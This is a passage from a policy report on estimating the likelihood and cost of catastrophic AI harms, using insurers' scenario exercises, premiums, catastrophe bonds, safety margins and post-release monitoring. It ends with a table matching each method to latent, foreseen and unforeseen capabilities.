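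*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI. In the Treasury's 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. Insurers have to estimate the property damage, business losses and disability claims, and how much they and the government would each pay. In an earlier scenario about nuclear power plants, the total was more than $240 billion.

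The best argument for copying the exercise is that it is cheap and that insurers have to take part. The whole terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year, and at least 90 per cent of the relevant insurers respond. By one estimate, more than 700 companies took part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in the 2023 scenario exercises run by Lloyd's, the insurance market. Insurers also already know a lot about the consequences of disasters, and this knowledge applies to new causes because, for example, a week without electricity costs a hospital about the same whether a storm or an AI agent caused the outage.

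Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI catastrophe could be global and could set off others, so its cost would be much harder to estimate than that of a bomb in one city. They reply that people also thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001, and that a thriving market for terrorism insurance now exists. This comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because that market depends on the government's promise to pay most of the cost of a very large attack.

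The terrorism insurance programme may also be the wrong model for AI. FDD (2026), a national security think tank in Washington, told the Treasury that the programme was not designed for cyber risk and that terrorism probably causes only a fraction of the cyber losses that companies want to insure. It recommends a separate federal programme for cyber insurance. The same problem would arise with AI, because an accident or an ordinary robbery can cost as much as an act of terrorism.

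Insurers are wary of AI. EconoFact reports that they often lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses, and that OpenAI has been unable to buy as much cover as it might need. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. This is a reason to doubt insurers' estimates of how often a disaster will happen, though not their estimates of what a described disaster would cost.

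### Does a price reveal a probability?

The Treasury's scenario question produces an estimate of the loss but not of its probability. The estimated loss in the nuclear scenario is $240 billion whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million. *Dark Speculation* proposes also asking underwriters for the probability, but the Treasury's exercise provides no evidence that they can estimate it.

Insurance premiums are an imperfect guide to how likely insurers think a loss is. An insurer that expects to pay out more often should charge more. But the U.S. Treasury collects data on terrorism premiums, and the form for its *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* has a separate column for policies that include terrorism cover at a charge of $0. The insurers who offer those policies presumably don't think an attack is impossible.

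The government's share of losses distorts the premium further. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), in 2025 the government would have paid 80 per cent of an insurer's losses above a deductible, up to an overall limit of $100 billion for the government and insurers together. An insurer with a $1 billion deductible and $10 billion of claims from a particular attack would pay the first $1 billion and a fifth of the other $9 billion, or $2.8 billion in total. If it charges $28 million a year for this risk, the premium seems to imply an annual probability of 1 per cent. Ignoring the government's share would give 0.28 per cent. If half the premium goes on expenses and profit, the right figure is 0.5 per cent rather than 1.

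Catastrophe bonds give a clearer signal of how likely investors think a disaster is. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that investors in these bonds earn a high yield but bear the losses if a predefined disaster happens. An investor who earns an extra 10 per cent a year, and would lose everything in the disaster, breaks even if the chance of it happening that year is about 9 per cent. Since investors want to be paid for taking the risk, they probably think the true figure is lower. But the price reflects only their beliefs, and they have no more past cases to draw on than anyone else. The bonds also can't cover a disaster that nobody has defined.

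A loss estimate is still useful without a probability, because it gives the size of the harm for the earlier break-even formula. A precaution that costs $1.2 billion a year and would halve the risk of the $240 billion disaster pays for itself if the annual chance of the disaster is above 1 per cent. People who can't agree on the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 1 per cent.

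### Safety margins and monitoring

A safety margin can allow for weak tests as well as for later progress. In the earlier example, a company lowered its limit on hacking tasks from 10 hours to about four to allow for six months of expected progress. If the company also suspects that its tests show only half of what the model can do, the limit should be about two hours.

The calculation is easy, but it depends on how much tests miss, which nobody knows. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave no margin for this. In aviation, a US government agency sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas AI companies choose their own limits and usually define them by what a model can do rather than by how much harm is acceptable.

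Monitoring after release can find dangers that the developer wasn't measuring, because it covers far more uses than testing before release does. Suppose a harm occurs once in 100,000 uses. A test with 3,000 trials has a 3 per cent chance of encountering it, while a service with a million uses a day will produce it about ten times a day. If one in every hundred cases leads to a report, the developer will hear about it roughly three times a month. The developer can then find the problem without having predicted it, provided somebody notices that the reports have something in common.

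Monitoring models after release reveals a harm only once people have suffered it. Developers also can't monitor open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Ziosi and colleagues describe current monitoring as voluntary and fragmented, with unresolved questions about users' privacy. To get earlier warning, Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability that any real prompt will elicit a dangerous answer, and forecasting how much longer the risk will stay low. This could reveal a growing danger before the first dangerous answer, but only for a behaviour that the developer has already defined.

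### Which methods suit which capabilities

| Method | Latent capability | Foreseen capability | Unforeseen capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests | Give an upper bound on how often it appears | Can measure the separate steps | No bound, since nobody would recognise it |
| Forecasts of rare answers | Estimate how often it will appear in wide use | Little use until a model shows some sign of it | None |
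| Open-ended testing | May reveal it | May reveal early signs | May reveal it if an existing model has it |
| Scenarios | Suggest what to test | Show how harm would follow and where to stop it | May turn it into a foreseen one |
| Expert estimates | Help to interpret near misses | Give a wide range of probabilities | None |
| Insurers' loss estimates | Show what is at stake | Show what is at stake | None |
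| Safety margins | Allow for weak tests | Allow for progress before the next test | Help only by accident |
| Monitoring | Finds it once people use it | Shows when it arrives | Finds it once somebody notices the harm |

A developer can estimate a probability from data only for latent capabilities, because the model already exists and testers can run it as often as their budget allows. Even then, the testers have to know roughly what to look for.

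No model with a foreseen capability exists to be tested, so the figures will come mainly from experts. The company worried about the attack on the banks could test the separate steps, ask insurers what a week without payments would cost, and work out how likely the attack would have to be to justify each precaution. This would give the company a much better basis for a decision than a paragraph in a risk document, though not a reliable probability.

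No method gives a meaningful probability of harm from a particular unforeseen capability, and a regulator should be suspicious of anyone who offers one. But people can add to the list of known dangers. For example, if an outsider at a scenario workshop mentions that different keys on a keyboard make slightly different sounds, the safety team can test that same afternoon whether the model can work out what someone typed during a recorded call.
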